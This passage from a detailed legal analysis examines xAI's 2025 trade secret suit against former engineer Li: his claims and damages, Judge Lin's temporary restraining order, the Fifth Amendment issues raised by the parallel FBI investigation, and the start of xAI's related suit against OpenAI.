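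Li will most likely argue that the certificate made no difference. He had copied the files a week earlier, so the lie can't have caused the copying. xAI says the certificate kept it from investigating him, but it found the upload ten days later. It would need to show that the delay harmed it, for example because Li passed files to someone else or destroyed evidence in that time. xAI has not alleged a date in that period for either.

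### Whether California's trade secrets act displaces the other claims

CUTSA may bar some of xAI's claims even though xAI did not sue under it. The DTSA leaves state remedies in place, but CUTSA replaces most other civil claims based on the misappropriation of a trade secret. To decide whether it replaces a claim, courts commonly ask whether the claim rests on the same core of facts as a trade secret claim would. In *InteliClear* the trial judge applied this rule to dismiss a claim of unfair competition.

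CUTSA doesn't displace the contract claims, because it expressly preserves contractual remedies. It could displace the section 502 claim, which concerns the same upload of the same files as the DTSA claim. But the California Penal Code allows such a suit "in addition to any other civil remedy". A judge could read those words as preserving the claim, or could decide that they don't override CUTSA when the only wrong is taking secret information.

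xAI might reply that some of the files were merely private, so a rule about trade secrets can't touch them. The state appeals court in *Silvaco* anticipated that argument. It reasoned that information is not property unless some law makes it so, and that a plaintiff who can point to no such law outside trade secrets has no other remedy for its theft. xAI would have to argue that section 502 is such a law.

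xAI could have pleaded the claim more safely by including deletion. Section 502 separately forbids deleting data without permission, and xAI says that Li deleted system logs from its laptop. That accusation would stand even if the laptop had held no secrets, but xAI based the claim only on the taking of data.

The fraud claim looks somewhat safer than the section 502 claim, because lying on August 1 is a different act from uploading files on July 25. Its weakness is that the alleged harm still depends on the trade secrets, since xAI says the lie let Li continue and conceal his misappropriation.

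### What xAI could recover

xAI asks for "actual, compensatory, treble, punitive, and exemplary damages", as if they were five separate sums. Actual damages are a form of compensation, and punitive and exemplary damages are two names for money meant to punish. "Treble" means tripling the award.

Under the DTSA, a plaintiff can collect at most three times its base damages. The summary of the U.S. Code's *§1836 Civil Proceedings* describes the base damages as compensation for the owner's actual losses and the taker's unfair gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court may add exemplary damages of "not more than 2 times" that amount, according to a list of remedies by the law firm Benesch.

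Here is an example with invented figures:

- A jury finds that the copying cost xAI $300,000 and that Li gained a further $200,000 not already counted in that loss. The base damages are $500,000.
- It also finds that he acted willfully and maliciously. The court may add up to $1,000,000.
- The maximum is $1,500,000, before any attorney's fees. xAI can't triple the $500,000 and then add exemplary damages again.

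If xAI proved only breach of contract and the same loss, it would ordinarily recover just the $300,000. It could not recover that loss more than once, even if it won on several claims.

Displacement matters because the fraud and section 502 claims could allow punitive damages above the DTSA's limit. Neither claim caps those damages at a fixed multiple, although the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely satisfy the Constitution. To obtain punitive damages, xAI would need clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, a heavier burden than usual in a civil case.

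Any multiplied damages award depends on the base amount, and xAI may struggle to prove a large one. xAI says a competitor could save billions, but those savings would go to the competitor rather than to Li. Under the DTSA, a royalty compensates for the unauthorized disclosure or use of a secret, so xAI would find it hard to obtain one for files that stayed in Li's storage. Li apparently never earned a salary from OpenAI, and xAI makes no specific claim to the money from his share sales.

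xAI itself says that the full harm "may be impossible to assess". This supports its request for court orders against Li, but it won't help xAI persuade a jury to award a particular sum.

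## The temporary restraining order of September 2, 2025

Judge Lin granted xAI's request for a temporary restraining order on September 2, the day she heard it. Because Monday was Labor Day, the lawyers had only one full working day between the complaint and the hearing. As is common, the judge worked from a draft order prepared by the requesting party, xAI, and she signed it "as modified".

### The terms of the order

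Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Li three business days, until September 5, to hand over his personal devices and online storage for a forensic examination of up to 14 days. The examiners could look for xAI's confidential information and delete it. The order's examples of online storage included Gmail, Google Drive and iCloud, so Li had to hand over his email as well as his phone and computers. Judge Lin did not specify who would carry out the examination, but under the access authorization Li had signed in August, it would have been an expert hired by xAI or its law firm.

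By the same deadline, Li had to return any papers and notebooks to xAI's lawyers and supply his passwords. If he claimed to have forgotten one, he had to help xAI reset it, so it mattered much less whether he had really forgotten the password to the critical account.

The order also required Li to list in writing every personal location, device and account where xAI's confidential information was or had ever been. The list covered only personal places, so Li could have left out a file stored on OpenAI's systems, but xAI could ask about that in expedited discovery. Ordinarily the two sides must meet to plan discovery before it begins, which can take weeks. Judge Lin instead gave Li seven days to answer xAI's written questions under oath and hand over documents, and ten days to sit for a deposition, which is questioning under oath in person. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI asked Li to identify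 people who might have received its data.

Until the order ended, Li could not possess, use, copy or disclose xAI's confidential information. He also could not delete related documents, wipe any device, or erase emails and messages from accounts he had used since February 26, 2024. Read literally, the ban on erasing messages covered even those unrelated to xAI. Judges often write such bans broadly because nobody yet knows which files will matter. In this case, xAI had also accused Li of deleting logs.

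Some of these terms were hard to reconcile. Li could neither keep the files nor destroy them, so he had to hand them over. But Judge Lin also forbade him to violate his confidentiality agreement, which required him to delete xAI's information from his own systems. He could comply with both terms only by leaving the deletion to the examiners. The 14-day limit applied to the surrender of his devices and accounts, but not to a separate ban on logging in to them. Read literally, that ban kept Li out of his own email even after the examination was over.

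The last two prohibitions barred Li from having any role or responsibility "pertaining to generative AI" at OpenAI or any other xAI competitor, and from communicating about generative AI with those companies' officers, employees, suppliers, consultants or customers. Both bans lasted until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession or control had been deleted.

The communication ban was broader than it looks. xAI counts Google and Anthropic among its direct competitors, and OpenAI alone has hundreds of millions of weekly users. If a ChatGPT subscriber is a "customer", Li could not have discussed chatbots with a friend who had a subscription. Nobody was likely to enforce the order that way, but Li had reason to be careful because violating it risked punishment for contempt. These two bans restrained only Li, so they did not expose OpenAI to that risk.

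### What changed from xAI's request

xAI had set out most of these terms in its complaint, in almost the same words. The order is gentler on devices and adds procedures for objections, but it leaves the work and communication bans as xAI wrote them. Some of the changes may be xAI's own, since its lawyers could have revised their request between the complaint and the draft order.

| Subject | Request in the complaint | Order |
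|---|---|---|
| Surrender of devices and accounts | 14 days | 14 days or less |
| New devices and accounts | No provision | Li may get them if he moves nothing there from the old ones |
| Devices and accounts covered | No general limit by date | Only those Li created or accessed since he started at xAI |
| Conversations with his lawyers | No provision | Li must list what he withholds as privileged and provide the rest by other means |
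| Self-incrimination | No provision | Li must identify by September 3 the parts he refuses to obey |
| Expedited discovery | Not in the complaint's list of requests | Granted, with deadlines of seven and ten days |
| Work and communication bans | Until xAI confirms deletion | Same |

Permission to buy new devices probably made the most difference to Li's daily life. xAI's wording left it unclear whether he could use a phone at all. The order let him buy one, but he would have to start without his old contacts and photographs.

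The date limit helped Li less. It excluded accounts he had not used since joining xAI, such as an email account he had abandoned as an undergraduate, but the order still covered a laptop from 2019 if he had opened it even once since joining.

The privilege procedure addressed the real risk that Li's phone and email contained advice from the criminal defense lawyer and the employment lawyer he had hired in August. Judge Lin suggested that an outside firm could copy the devices and redact the privileged material before producing the rest. She set up a separate procedure for his Fifth Amendment objections to the surrender and discovery terms.

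### The test for emergency relief

To get a temporary restraining order, a plaintiff must normally pass the same four-part test as for a preliminary injunction. The US Supreme Court set it out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over the Navy's use of sonar. The plaintiff must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money could not repair later;
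- the balance of hardships favors it;
- the order is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit also allows a looser version of the test. Under *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a plaintiff that raises "serious questions" about the merits can get an order without showing that it will probably win, if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor. It must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the order is in the public interest.

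Suppose the paint company whose chemist emailed herself the formula has only an even chance of proving that it is a secret, because rivals may already know it. If the chemist publishes the formula next week, the company can never make it secret again, but she would lose very little by locking it away for five weeks. A judge could order her to do that under the looser test.

xAI's evidence on the merits was its security logs and Li's alleged confession. On irreparable harm, it pointed to a clause in the confidentiality agreement. By signing it, Li had accepted that even a threatened violation would "constitute immediate and irreparable injury" to xAI. Judges generally treat a clause like this as some evidence of harm, but they still have to decide for themselves. xAI's better argument was that once a secret gets out, no court can make it secret again.

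xAI also called the burden on Li "slight" and said that an injunction would protect innovation, competition and lawful business practices. Having to return files he had no right to keep is indeed a slight burden. A ban on working in his field is not, especially for someone who had already resigned to take a job in it. It also reduces competition for skilled workers, which California regards as a public interest too.

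Under federal rules, a plaintiff who gets an emergency order normally posts a bond, from which the defendant can recover losses, such as lost pay, if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges in the Ninth Circuit may set the amount at zero. Li had agreed in his contract that xAI could seek an injunction without a bond, and Judge Lin mentioned no bond in the order.

### What Judge Lin found

Judge Lin found in a single written sentence that xAI's evidence "establishes the elements necessary" for a restraining order and that there was good cause for expedited discovery. She referred to what she had said in court that day for her reasons. She did not go through the four parts of the test in writing or say which of xAI's five claims she had relied on.

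Tishler went further in her Beck Reed Riden post on xAI's amended complaint against OpenAI, writing that the order confirms the court "already found a likelihood of success on the merits" of the trade secret claim against Li. A likelihood of success is one of the usual requirements for a temporary restraining order, so Judge Lin may well have found that xAI would probably win on at least one claim. But the written order doesn't show that it was the trade secret claim.

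The order appears to rest more on the contract claim than on the trade secret claim. Judge Lin described xAI's motion as an attempt to stop acts "in breach of" the confidentiality agreement, and she used that agreement's definition of confidential information throughout. The words "trade secret" don't appear in the six-page order. Because the agreement also protects information that is not a trade secret, she could have granted the order without deciding whether any of the files was a trade secret. She could also have applied the looser test and found only serious questions on the merits. She may have addressed the trade secret claim when she gave her reasons at the hearing, and a transcript would show whether she did.

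Because Li's lawyer made the concession that Bloomberg Law reported, Judge Lin probably heard less argument against xAI's evidence than she would have if Li had fully contested it, which is another reason to give the finding little weight.

In a later xAI case, by contrast, the judge ruled expressly on likelihood of success. xAI had asked the court to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The judge refused because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, and criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

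Judge Lin first dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees". She was taking xAI's allegations as true at that stage, so this was not a finding that xAI would win.

### The legal limits on the work ban

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an injunction may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". A judge may place conditions on a job, but must base them on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The injunction also may not conflict with a state law that prohibits restraints on practicing a lawful profession.

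California has such a law. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids non-compete agreements, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. The California Supreme Court held in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) that this applies even to narrow non-competes.

If Judge Lin relied on xAI's contract claims, the DTSA's limits may not have governed the order. California law would still have limited xAI, because its restrictions apply to contracts. xAI doesn't claim that Li signed a non-compete agreement, and it had to justify the ban as a way of protecting its files.

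The order allowed Li to join OpenAI in a job unrelated to generative AI, or to work on generative AI for an employer that didn't compete with xAI. Tishler's description for Beck Reed Riden, that the order kept him from "any role at OpenAI", is therefore too broad. Judge Lin put a condition on his employment and did not forbid it, but this made little practical difference to a researcher who had spent his time at xAI training a language model and was about to join the maker of ChatGPT.

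The evidence gives the order firmer support. xAI alleged that Li had copied files, hidden the copying and withheld a password, so it was not relying only on what he had learned at work. The ban was also due to end once the files were gone, even though Li would still remember how xAI built Grok. The ban therefore differs from one based on inevitable disclosure, a theory California rejects, under which his memory alone could have kept him out of the job.

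xAI also limited how long it wanted the ban to last. In its complaint it asked for a permanent injunction against keeping or using the files, but requested the work and communication bans only for the period before a final judgment. That makes them easier to defend in California than a lasting bar on competition would be.

The best argument for the work ban is that xAI could more easily detect a violation of it. Judge Lin had already forbidden Li to use or disclose the files, and Li's lawyers could have argued that this made the ban unnecessary, since xAI was safe wherever he worked if he obeyed. But xAI had little chance of noticing if he consulted a stolen file at OpenAI, whereas a job on ChatGPT would be hard to hide.

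That argument is weaker for the communication ban, which covered even conversations about published research unrelated to xAI's files and would have made a job interview at any AI competitor almost impossible. Of all the order's terms, the ban is the hardest to reconcile with a law that allows conditions on employment only where there is evidence of threatened misappropriation.

In *Trade Secret Protection and Intensified Rivalry in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the French law firm DDG called the order "sweeping" and described European Union law as less coercive than American law. DDG correctly wrote that relief under the DTSA can extend to employment restrictions, but it left out the limits Congress attached to them.

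### xAI's power to end the ban

The more serious objection is that xAI decided when the ban would end. xAI competes with the companies that might have hired Li, so it had an interest in keeping him away from them. Judge Lin set no deadline for xAI to confirm deletion, set no standard for when it should do so, and did not appoint a neutral expert to certify the deletion.

Even if the examiners had deleted every copy they found by the tenth day, xAI could have said that it still suspected a copy in an account Li had not disclosed. What happened in August would have given it some reason for suspicion, and Li could hardly have proved that no such account existed. He could not end the ban by deleting files himself, because the order forbade that. He might also have been unable to give the examiners some of his devices, because federal agents had seized them.

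The contract's definition of confidential information makes this worse because it includes "any and all confidential knowledge", and Li could not delete what he knew. Judge Lin presumably meant files and documents, since an examiner can delete those. Read literally, the order would have kept Li out of generative AI for as long as the ban lasted merely because of what he knew, which the DTSA does not allow.

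Congress included more safeguards for a harsher remedy in the same law, seizure. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can have federal officers seize property without first hearing from its owner. The court then keeps the material and can appoint a neutral specialist to separate the trade secrets from everything else. It must hold a hearing within seven days unless the people affected agree to another date, and anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can sue. xAI did not ask for a seizure in its complaint, so these protections didn't apply. Judge Lin could still have let a neutral expert decide when the deletion was complete.

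The whole order was due to expire at 9 p.m. on October 7, a date Li's side had agreed to at the hearing. This protected Li to some extent, because the work and communication bans would then lapse even if xAI had not confirmed deletion. He could also have asked Judge Lin to lift them sooner if xAI stalled. Reuters reported that the order would last until xAI confirmed deletion, but that condition applied only to those bans.

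xAI's control was therefore limited to five weeks at first, and the objection would grow stronger with every extension. Judge Lin could extend the order for good cause, or the parties could agree to extend it. Emergency cases can move slowly. In a trademark suit against OpenAI and others, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) came ten months after the restraining order. For Li, the expiry date may not have mattered much in any case. By Tishler's account, OpenAI withdrew its job offer after Judge Lin issued the order.

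## The criminal investigation, Li's right to silence and the case since September 2025

When Judge Lin ordered Li to surrender his devices on September 2, the FBI already had many of them. On August 27, the day before xAI sued, agents with warrants had searched Li, his home, his car and his hotel room, according to Li's filings, which Tishler summarized for Beck Reed Riden. They took three phones, several computers, a flash drive, notepads, notebooks, books, bank receipts and keys.

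A judge issues a search warrant after hearing only from the government, and needs only probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrants therefore don't show that Li committed a crime. Tishler doesn't say who alerted the FBI. xAI is the obvious candidate, because by its own account it had found the copying 16 days earlier and had the logs.

The government also formally told Li that he was the "subject" of a criminal investigation. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors defines a "subject" as a person whose conduct falls within the scope of a grand jury's investigation, and a "target" as someone prosecutors have substantial evidence against and will probably charge.

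Bloomberg Law reported that at the September 2 hearing, Li's lawyer warned that Li might need access to the seized electronics to comply with parts of the restraining order. xAI may have needed the hardware less than it seemed to, since it had already examined some of Li's devices in August. But it still lacked the password to the critical account and a full list of where its files had gone. Li was the person best able to provide this information, which could also help prosecutors.

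### What prosecutors would have to prove

The likely charge is theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code. In Tishler's summary, the government must prove that:

- the defendant stole the information or obtained it improperly;
- he knew it was proprietary;
- it was a trade secret;
- he intended to use it for someone other than its owner;
- he knew the owner would be harmed;
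- the secret related to a product or service in interstate or international commerce.

Each count carries up to ten years in prison and a substantial fine. The government must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than xAI must meet in its civil suit.

The biggest difference between a criminal case and xAI's civil claim is intent. Under the DTSA, xAI can win by proving that Li acquired its secrets improperly, whatever he meant to do with them. Under section 1832, prosecutors would have to prove that he meant the secrets to economically benefit someone other than xAI. That could be Li himself, so they wouldn't need to show that he planned to give anything to OpenAI. If he kept the files only as a memento of his work, he would have a defense to a criminal charge but could still lose the lawsuit.

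Prosecutors could avoid one weakness in xAI's case, its vague description of the secrets, by charging attempted theft. Section 1832 covers attempts, and some federal appeals courts have held that a person can be guilty of attempted theft if he believed the information was a trade secret, even if it wasn't.

Tishler lists several prosecutions to show how severe the punishment can be. Xiaorong You received 14 years in 2022 for stealing formulas for coatings free of the chemical BPA. Klaus Pflugbeil received two years in 2024 after pleading guilty to conspiring to send an electric vehicle company's secrets. Xiaorong You's sentence is a poor guide to what Li might face, because a jury had also convicted her of wire fraud and of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents. xAI's complaint doesn't accuse Li of either crime.

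The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is closer in subject but also has a foreign element. *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reported that Ding faced four counts of trade secret theft and had secretly worked with two China-based companies. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, which announced the jury's guilty verdict in January 2026.

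### No public charge found by December 2026

Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no charge against Li, no guilty plea and no announcement that prosecutors had decided not to charge him. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* reproduces part of a February 25, 2026 article in which Tishler was still discussing what would follow "if" prosecutors succeeded.

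Li could still face criminal charges despite the absence of news. Prosecutors don't have to announce that they have dropped an investigation, and a court can keep an indictment sealed until an arrest. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge of this kind, so they would have until July 2030 for copying on July 25, 2025. In Ding's case, the first indictment came in March 2024, about 11 months after the conduct that prosecutors described at trial ended.

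The US Attorney's office for Li's district prosecutes engineers for taking files from their employers. In one case, a grand jury indicted three people on charges of conspiring to steal secrets from Google and other technology companies and of obstructing justice, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The government said confidential data in that case had gone to Iran.

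### When handing something over counts as testimony

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling people to give testimony that could incriminate them. A defendant can claim this privilege in a civil lawsuit too, because prosecutors could use what he says there. A court order keeping his answers confidential may not protect him, because the Ninth Circuit held in a 1995 case involving the law firm Meserve, Mumper & Hughes that a grand jury can obtain civil testimony despite such an order.

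The privilege covers testimony but generally not the contents of files a person created voluntarily. Handing over a file, however, can itself convey information. Suppose a judge orders the paint company's chemist to surrender the blue notebook that her old employer saw on her desk. Complying reveals almost nothing, because everyone already knows that the notebook exists and is hers. If the judge instead orders her to surrender "everything that contains the formula", she has to search her memory, pick out the right papers and, in effect, tell the court that she has the formula and knows where it is.

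The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Fisher v. United States* (1976). Producing documents can amount to testimony that they exist, that the person has them and that they are the ones the government asked for. But if the government already knows all this, the person adds little by confirming it, and the privilege doesn't apply. Lawyers call this the "foregone conclusion" exception. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the Court refused to apply the exception to a man who had assembled 13,120 pages in response to a broad subpoena, because prosecutors hadn't known what documents he had and he had used his own mind to sort them.

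Courts disagree about whether a judge can compel someone to reveal a password, which is more like answering a question than handing over a phone. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in *Commonwealth v. Davis* (2019) that a judge cannot. New Jersey's allowed it in *State v. Andrews* (2020), reasoning that the passcodes' existence and the defendant's knowledge of them were foregone conclusions. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Payne* (2024) that police could use a parolee's thumb to unlock his phone because this took no thought on his part. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to a password, which a person has to remember.

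### The engineers who could not take back their devices

The closest comparison to Li's case is *Moog Inc. v. Skyryse, Inc.*, a dispute between two aviation companies that the US District Court for the Western District of New York decided in October 2022. Two engineers, Robert Alin Pilkington and Misook Kim, had left Moog for Skyryse. Moog accused them of copying more than 136,000 files, a figure it later raised to over 1.3 million. Four days after Moog sued, the engineers agreed to a court order requiring them to give a forensics firm every device they had used in the previous year, and they complied.

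About two months later, they received grand jury subpoenas in a parallel criminal investigation and hired criminal lawyers. In July they cut off Moog's access to the devices, and in August they asked for the devices back. They argued that turning over the devices was testimony, because nobody yet knew whether the devices contained Moog's secrets. Magistrate Judge Jeremiah McCarthy rejected this argument and added that they had waived any privilege by agreeing to the search.

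Judge Lawrence Vilardo upheld the ruling without deciding the question of waiver. He wrote that the engineers had confused the devices' contents with their existence. Because they admitted that the devices were theirs, handing them over communicated nothing incriminating, whatever an examiner might find inside. Like Li's lawyers, the engineers had invoked *Hubbell*, but Vilardo answered that the order required them to turn over all the devices, so they did not have to work out which ones held Moog's secrets.

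| | Pilkington and Kim | Li |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to a search | A court order they consented to | A private agreement with xAI, followed by a court order |
| Lawyers when they agreed | None at first, but they reaffirmed the agreement after hiring one | A criminal defense lawyer and an employment lawyer |
| First known sign of the criminal investigation | About two months after the agreement | Nine days after the agreement |
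| Information they had to supply | None about which devices held the secrets | Passwords and a list of every place that had held xAI's confidential information |

xAI could use *Moog* to demand any phone or computer that Li still had. Nobody seems to dispute which devices were his, and the restraining order covered every device and account he had used since joining xAI, not just those with stolen files on them. Li had also agreed to a search with a criminal lawyer advising him, so he could hardly say that he hadn't understood the risk. His agreement with xAI was private, however, and giving the company access voluntarily in August didn't necessarily waive his right to resist a judge's order in September.

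The comparison fails for the written list because the list required the kind of identification that Vilardo said the engineers did not have to make. Writing it would amount to a confession that Li had the files, and it would show where to find them.

The critical account is an intermediate case because Li's counsel had told xAI that he didn't remember its password, which comes close to conceding that the account was his. xAI could therefore argue that Li's control of it was a foregone conclusion. It couldn't make that argument about accounts it hadn't discovered. Li's duty to help reset forgotten passwords raised the same problem, because resetting a password through his own phone or email would show that he controlled the account.

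*Moog* doesn't bind Judge Lin, who sits in another part of the country, and a ruling from her own district offers Li some help. In *Tesla, Inc. v. Cao*, Tesla was suing a former engineer and demanded information from Zhang, who was not a party to the suit. The court refused, partly because the demands might interfere with a pending criminal prosecution, a concern the US Attorney had raised. It also held that the "striking breadth" of the demands entitled Zhang to claim the privilege. Li could make a similar argument against an order covering all his devices and accounts. But Zhang's conduct had only speculative relevance to Tesla's claims, whereas xAI's lawsuit is entirely about Li's conduct.

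### Li's objections and the order of September 9

Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had anticipated the dispute in the restraining order. She gave Li one day to identify the terms he wouldn't obey and gave both sides until September 8 to file briefs of up to ten pages. She also indicated that he could object only to the terms requiring him to hand things over or answer questions. The bans on using the files, deleting evidence and working on generative AI for a competitor didn't appear to raise a Fifth Amendment issue, since he could obey them without disclosing anything.

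Li invoked the privilege against many of xAI's written questions and document requests, especially those asking him to identify devices, accounts or people that might have received xAI's data. According to Beck Reed Riden, his lawyers called the requests "wide-ranging, broad-sweeping discovery" designed to supply evidence to law enforcement. Li's answers could help prove elements of the crime. Naming an account that held the files would help prove that he took them, and naming a recipient would help prove that he meant to benefit someone other than xAI.

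Tishler doesn't describe xAI's brief, but its strongest argument was probably that Li had already agreed to a search and allegedly admitted in writing in August that he took files, so much of what he refused to say was already known. As far as xAI's account shows, nobody compelled that statement, so the Fifth Amendment wouldn't keep prosecutors from using it. But xAI wouldn't learn from the admission where every copy was or who had seen the files, and Li could still incriminate himself further by answering those questions.

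On September 9, the day after the briefs were due, Judge Lin gave each side part of what it wanted. Li had to attend a deposition and respond to xAI's discovery requests, but he could claim the privilege question by question. He would have little reason to refuse to say when he joined xAI, for example, but a strong reason to refuse to say where he had put the source code. xAI could ask the judge to rule on any refusal it thought unjustified.

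Tishler doesn't say how the order dealt with the passwords or the written list of storage places, the terms that differed most from those in *Moog*. There is no public account of whether the deposition took place or what Li said.

Judge Lin also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties "without further delay". Li's Fifth Amendment privilege belongs only to him, and companies have no such privilege, so xAI could ask OpenAI for its messages with Li or ask a cloud provider for login records for his accounts. Getting the files themselves would have been harder. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally stops providers from giving the contents of an account to a private litigant without the user's consent, and ordering Li to consent could restart the argument about his privilege.

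### What silence can cost in a civil case

In a criminal trial, prosecutors may not ask the jury to treat a defendant's silence as a sign of guilt. But the US Supreme Court held in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) that in a civil case, the Fifth Amendment allows an adverse inference against a party who refuses to testify in response to evidence against him. If xAI asked Li whether he copied its files and he refused to answer, a jury could infer that the true answer would have hurt him.

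Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Doe v. Glanzer* (2000), a court can allow an adverse inference from a party's silence only if there is independent evidence of the fact in question, the party asking for the inference has a substantial need for the information, and there is no less burdensome way to get it. xAI could offer its security logs as independent evidence that Li copied the files, but it has published nothing comparable to show that he gave them to anyone. His refusal to say who received them wouldn't by itself prove that anyone did.

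The rule therefore helps xAI most with the allegation it can already support best. xAI would also need the inference less as it obtained records from other sources. Staying silent now could also prevent Li from testifying later, because judges sometimes bar a party from testifying at trial about subjects he refused to discuss in discovery.

Li's silence would be even less useful to xAI in its suit against OpenAI. He apparently never worked for OpenAI, so it would be hard to justify holding his refusal to answer against the company. Tishler expected xAI to have to rely instead on forensic evidence, third-party records and circumstantial proof.

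### When a court pauses a civil case

A defendant in Li's position can ask the judge to postpone the lawsuit until the criminal matter is over, which would spare him the choice between incriminating himself and losing the lawsuit by staying silent. The Constitution doesn't ordinarily entitle him to a postponement. Under *Keating v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1995), judges in the Ninth Circuit consider how far the civil case threatens the defendant's right to silence. They also weigh the plaintiff's interest in moving quickly, the burden on the defendant, the court's efficiency, and the interests of the public and of people outside the lawsuit.

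The lawsuit and the criminal investigation overlap almost completely, which favors pausing the lawsuit, but the lack of a known indictment weighs against a pause. In *Federal Savings & Loan Insurance Corp. v. Molinaro* (1989), the Ninth Circuit said that the argument for a pause is much weaker before an indictment, since a judge could leave the plaintiff waiting for charges that never come. xAI could also argue that any copies still in Li's accounts might spread during a pause. Judge Lin could address that concern by postponing only Li's testimony and keeping the restrictions on the files in place. No public report says that Li asked for a pause or that the judge granted one.

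xAI has taken the other side of this question when it was the defendant. In 2026, it asked a federal judge in San José to pause a proposed class action over sexualized images generated by Grok while related criminal proceedings continued, according to KQED.

Waiting for a criminal case can help a plaintiff too. If a jury convicted Li of stealing xAI's trade secrets, he generally couldn't dispute in the civil case any fact the jury necessarily decided. An acquittal wouldn't prevent xAI from trying to prove its civil claims, because xAI wouldn't have been a party to the prosecution and has a lower burden of proof.

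Tishler goes further and overstates the effect of a conviction or guilty plea, writing that it would "essentially establish" the theft in xAI's suit against OpenAI as well. xAI could offer the conviction as evidence there, but OpenAI would have had no chance to defend itself at Li's trial and could still contest whether the files were trade secrets.

### What is known of the case after September 2025

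The US District Court for the Northern District of California originally scheduled the preliminary injunction hearing for October 7, with Li's written opposition due on September 16. In a post on the September 9 order, Tishler gives the hearing date as December 2. Judge Lin had said that if the parties agreed to a later hearing, they must also confirm good cause to extend the restraining order until then. If they moved the date that way, the order, including its work and communication bans, lasted three months instead of the five weeks Li's side had accepted.

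Almost no public records were found for the period after that. They don't show whether the December 2 hearing took place, whether Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction or whether the restraining order lapsed. They also don't show a settlement, a referral to arbitration, a dismissal or a trial date. Judge Lin had offered in September to send the parties to a magistrate judge for an emergency settlement conference if both wanted one, but it isn't known whether they accepted.

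The latest dated statement about the lawsuit is from June 16, 2026, when Stempel reported that xAI was suing Li separately and that Li denied wrongdoing. This was one line of background in an article about the OpenAI case, and Stempel gave no details of any recent filing or ruling against Li, so it is weak evidence that the case was still pending that month. As of early December 2026, the available sources don't establish whether *X.AI Corp. v. Li* is active, paused or closed. The court's docket, which the public can read online for a small fee, should show the case's status.

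## The suit against OpenAI and its first dismissal in February 2026

xAI sued OpenAI on September 24, 2025, less than four weeks after it sued Li. According to Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025), xAI said it had discovered a campaign against it while investigating him. Li was not a defendant in the new suit. His conduct was now part of xAI's evidence against a company, and xAI had to connect it to something that OpenAI had done.

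xAI made three claims: misappropriation under the DTSA, interference with its business prospects, and unfair competition under California law. The second and third depended on the first, since the only wrongful act xAI alleged under either was the theft of trade secrets. xAI asked the court to treat the case as related to the one against Li.

### The alleged hiring scheme

xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" to get at its secrets, as Bloomberg Law reported. The eight appear to be Li, a second engineer named Jimmy Fraiture, a finance executive whom xAI didn't name, and five others whom it did. If so, OpenAI hired at most seven of them, because Li never started.

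According to xAI, OpenAI wanted xAI's source code and methods for launching data centers quickly. Li and Fraiture had access to the code. The finance executive spent three months at xAI, then took a job at OpenAI focused on data centers. xAI did not allege that he had taken any documents, but said he had called its data center operations its "secret sauce", refused to sign a termination certificate and sworn at the company. OpenAI pointed out that the words xAI quoted were about the data center team, and a group of people can't be a trade secret. It also said he first made contact with OpenAI several weeks after he left xAI.

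xAI's original accusation against the other five was only that they had known confidential things and had changed jobs. OpenAI asked Judge Lin to strike those paragraphs if she didn't dismiss the whole suit.

### The recruiter's messages and the downloads

Li and Fraiture dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter, Tifa Chen, partly through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. xAI alleged that on July 24 Chen told Li on Signal that she had sent him a link, which xAI believed led to a cloud storage location. xAI also alleged that Li uploaded its source code the next day. The table combines xAI's allegations with the dates that OpenAI admitted in its answer.

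| Date in 2025 | Li | Fraiture |
|---|---|---|
| July 13 | Gives OpenAI an interview presentation, xAI alleges; OpenAI denies it | |
| July 17 | Is already in contact with Chen | Has a calendar invitation from Chen |
| July 24 | Receives the message about the link, xAI alleges | Is due to visit OpenAI |
| July 25 | Uploads source code to his personal cloud account, xAI alleges | |
| July 28–30 | OpenAI sends an offer on July 28 | OpenAI sends an offer on July 29; he accepts by July 30 |
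| July 31 | | Copies source code to a personal device, xAI alleges |
| August 1 | Has accepted by this date | |
| September 2 | Judge Lin issues the restraining order | Starts work at OpenAI |

xAI's account of Li was that OpenAI had been "unsatisfied" with his presentation and "strung Li along" until he took the code, and only then offered him the job. The dates allow this. But for the offer to have been a reward, somebody at OpenAI had to learn over a single weekend that Li had the code. xAI seems to have read one of Chen's messages as referring to the download. OpenAI answered that she knew nothing about it and that her message "could not and did not pertain to it".

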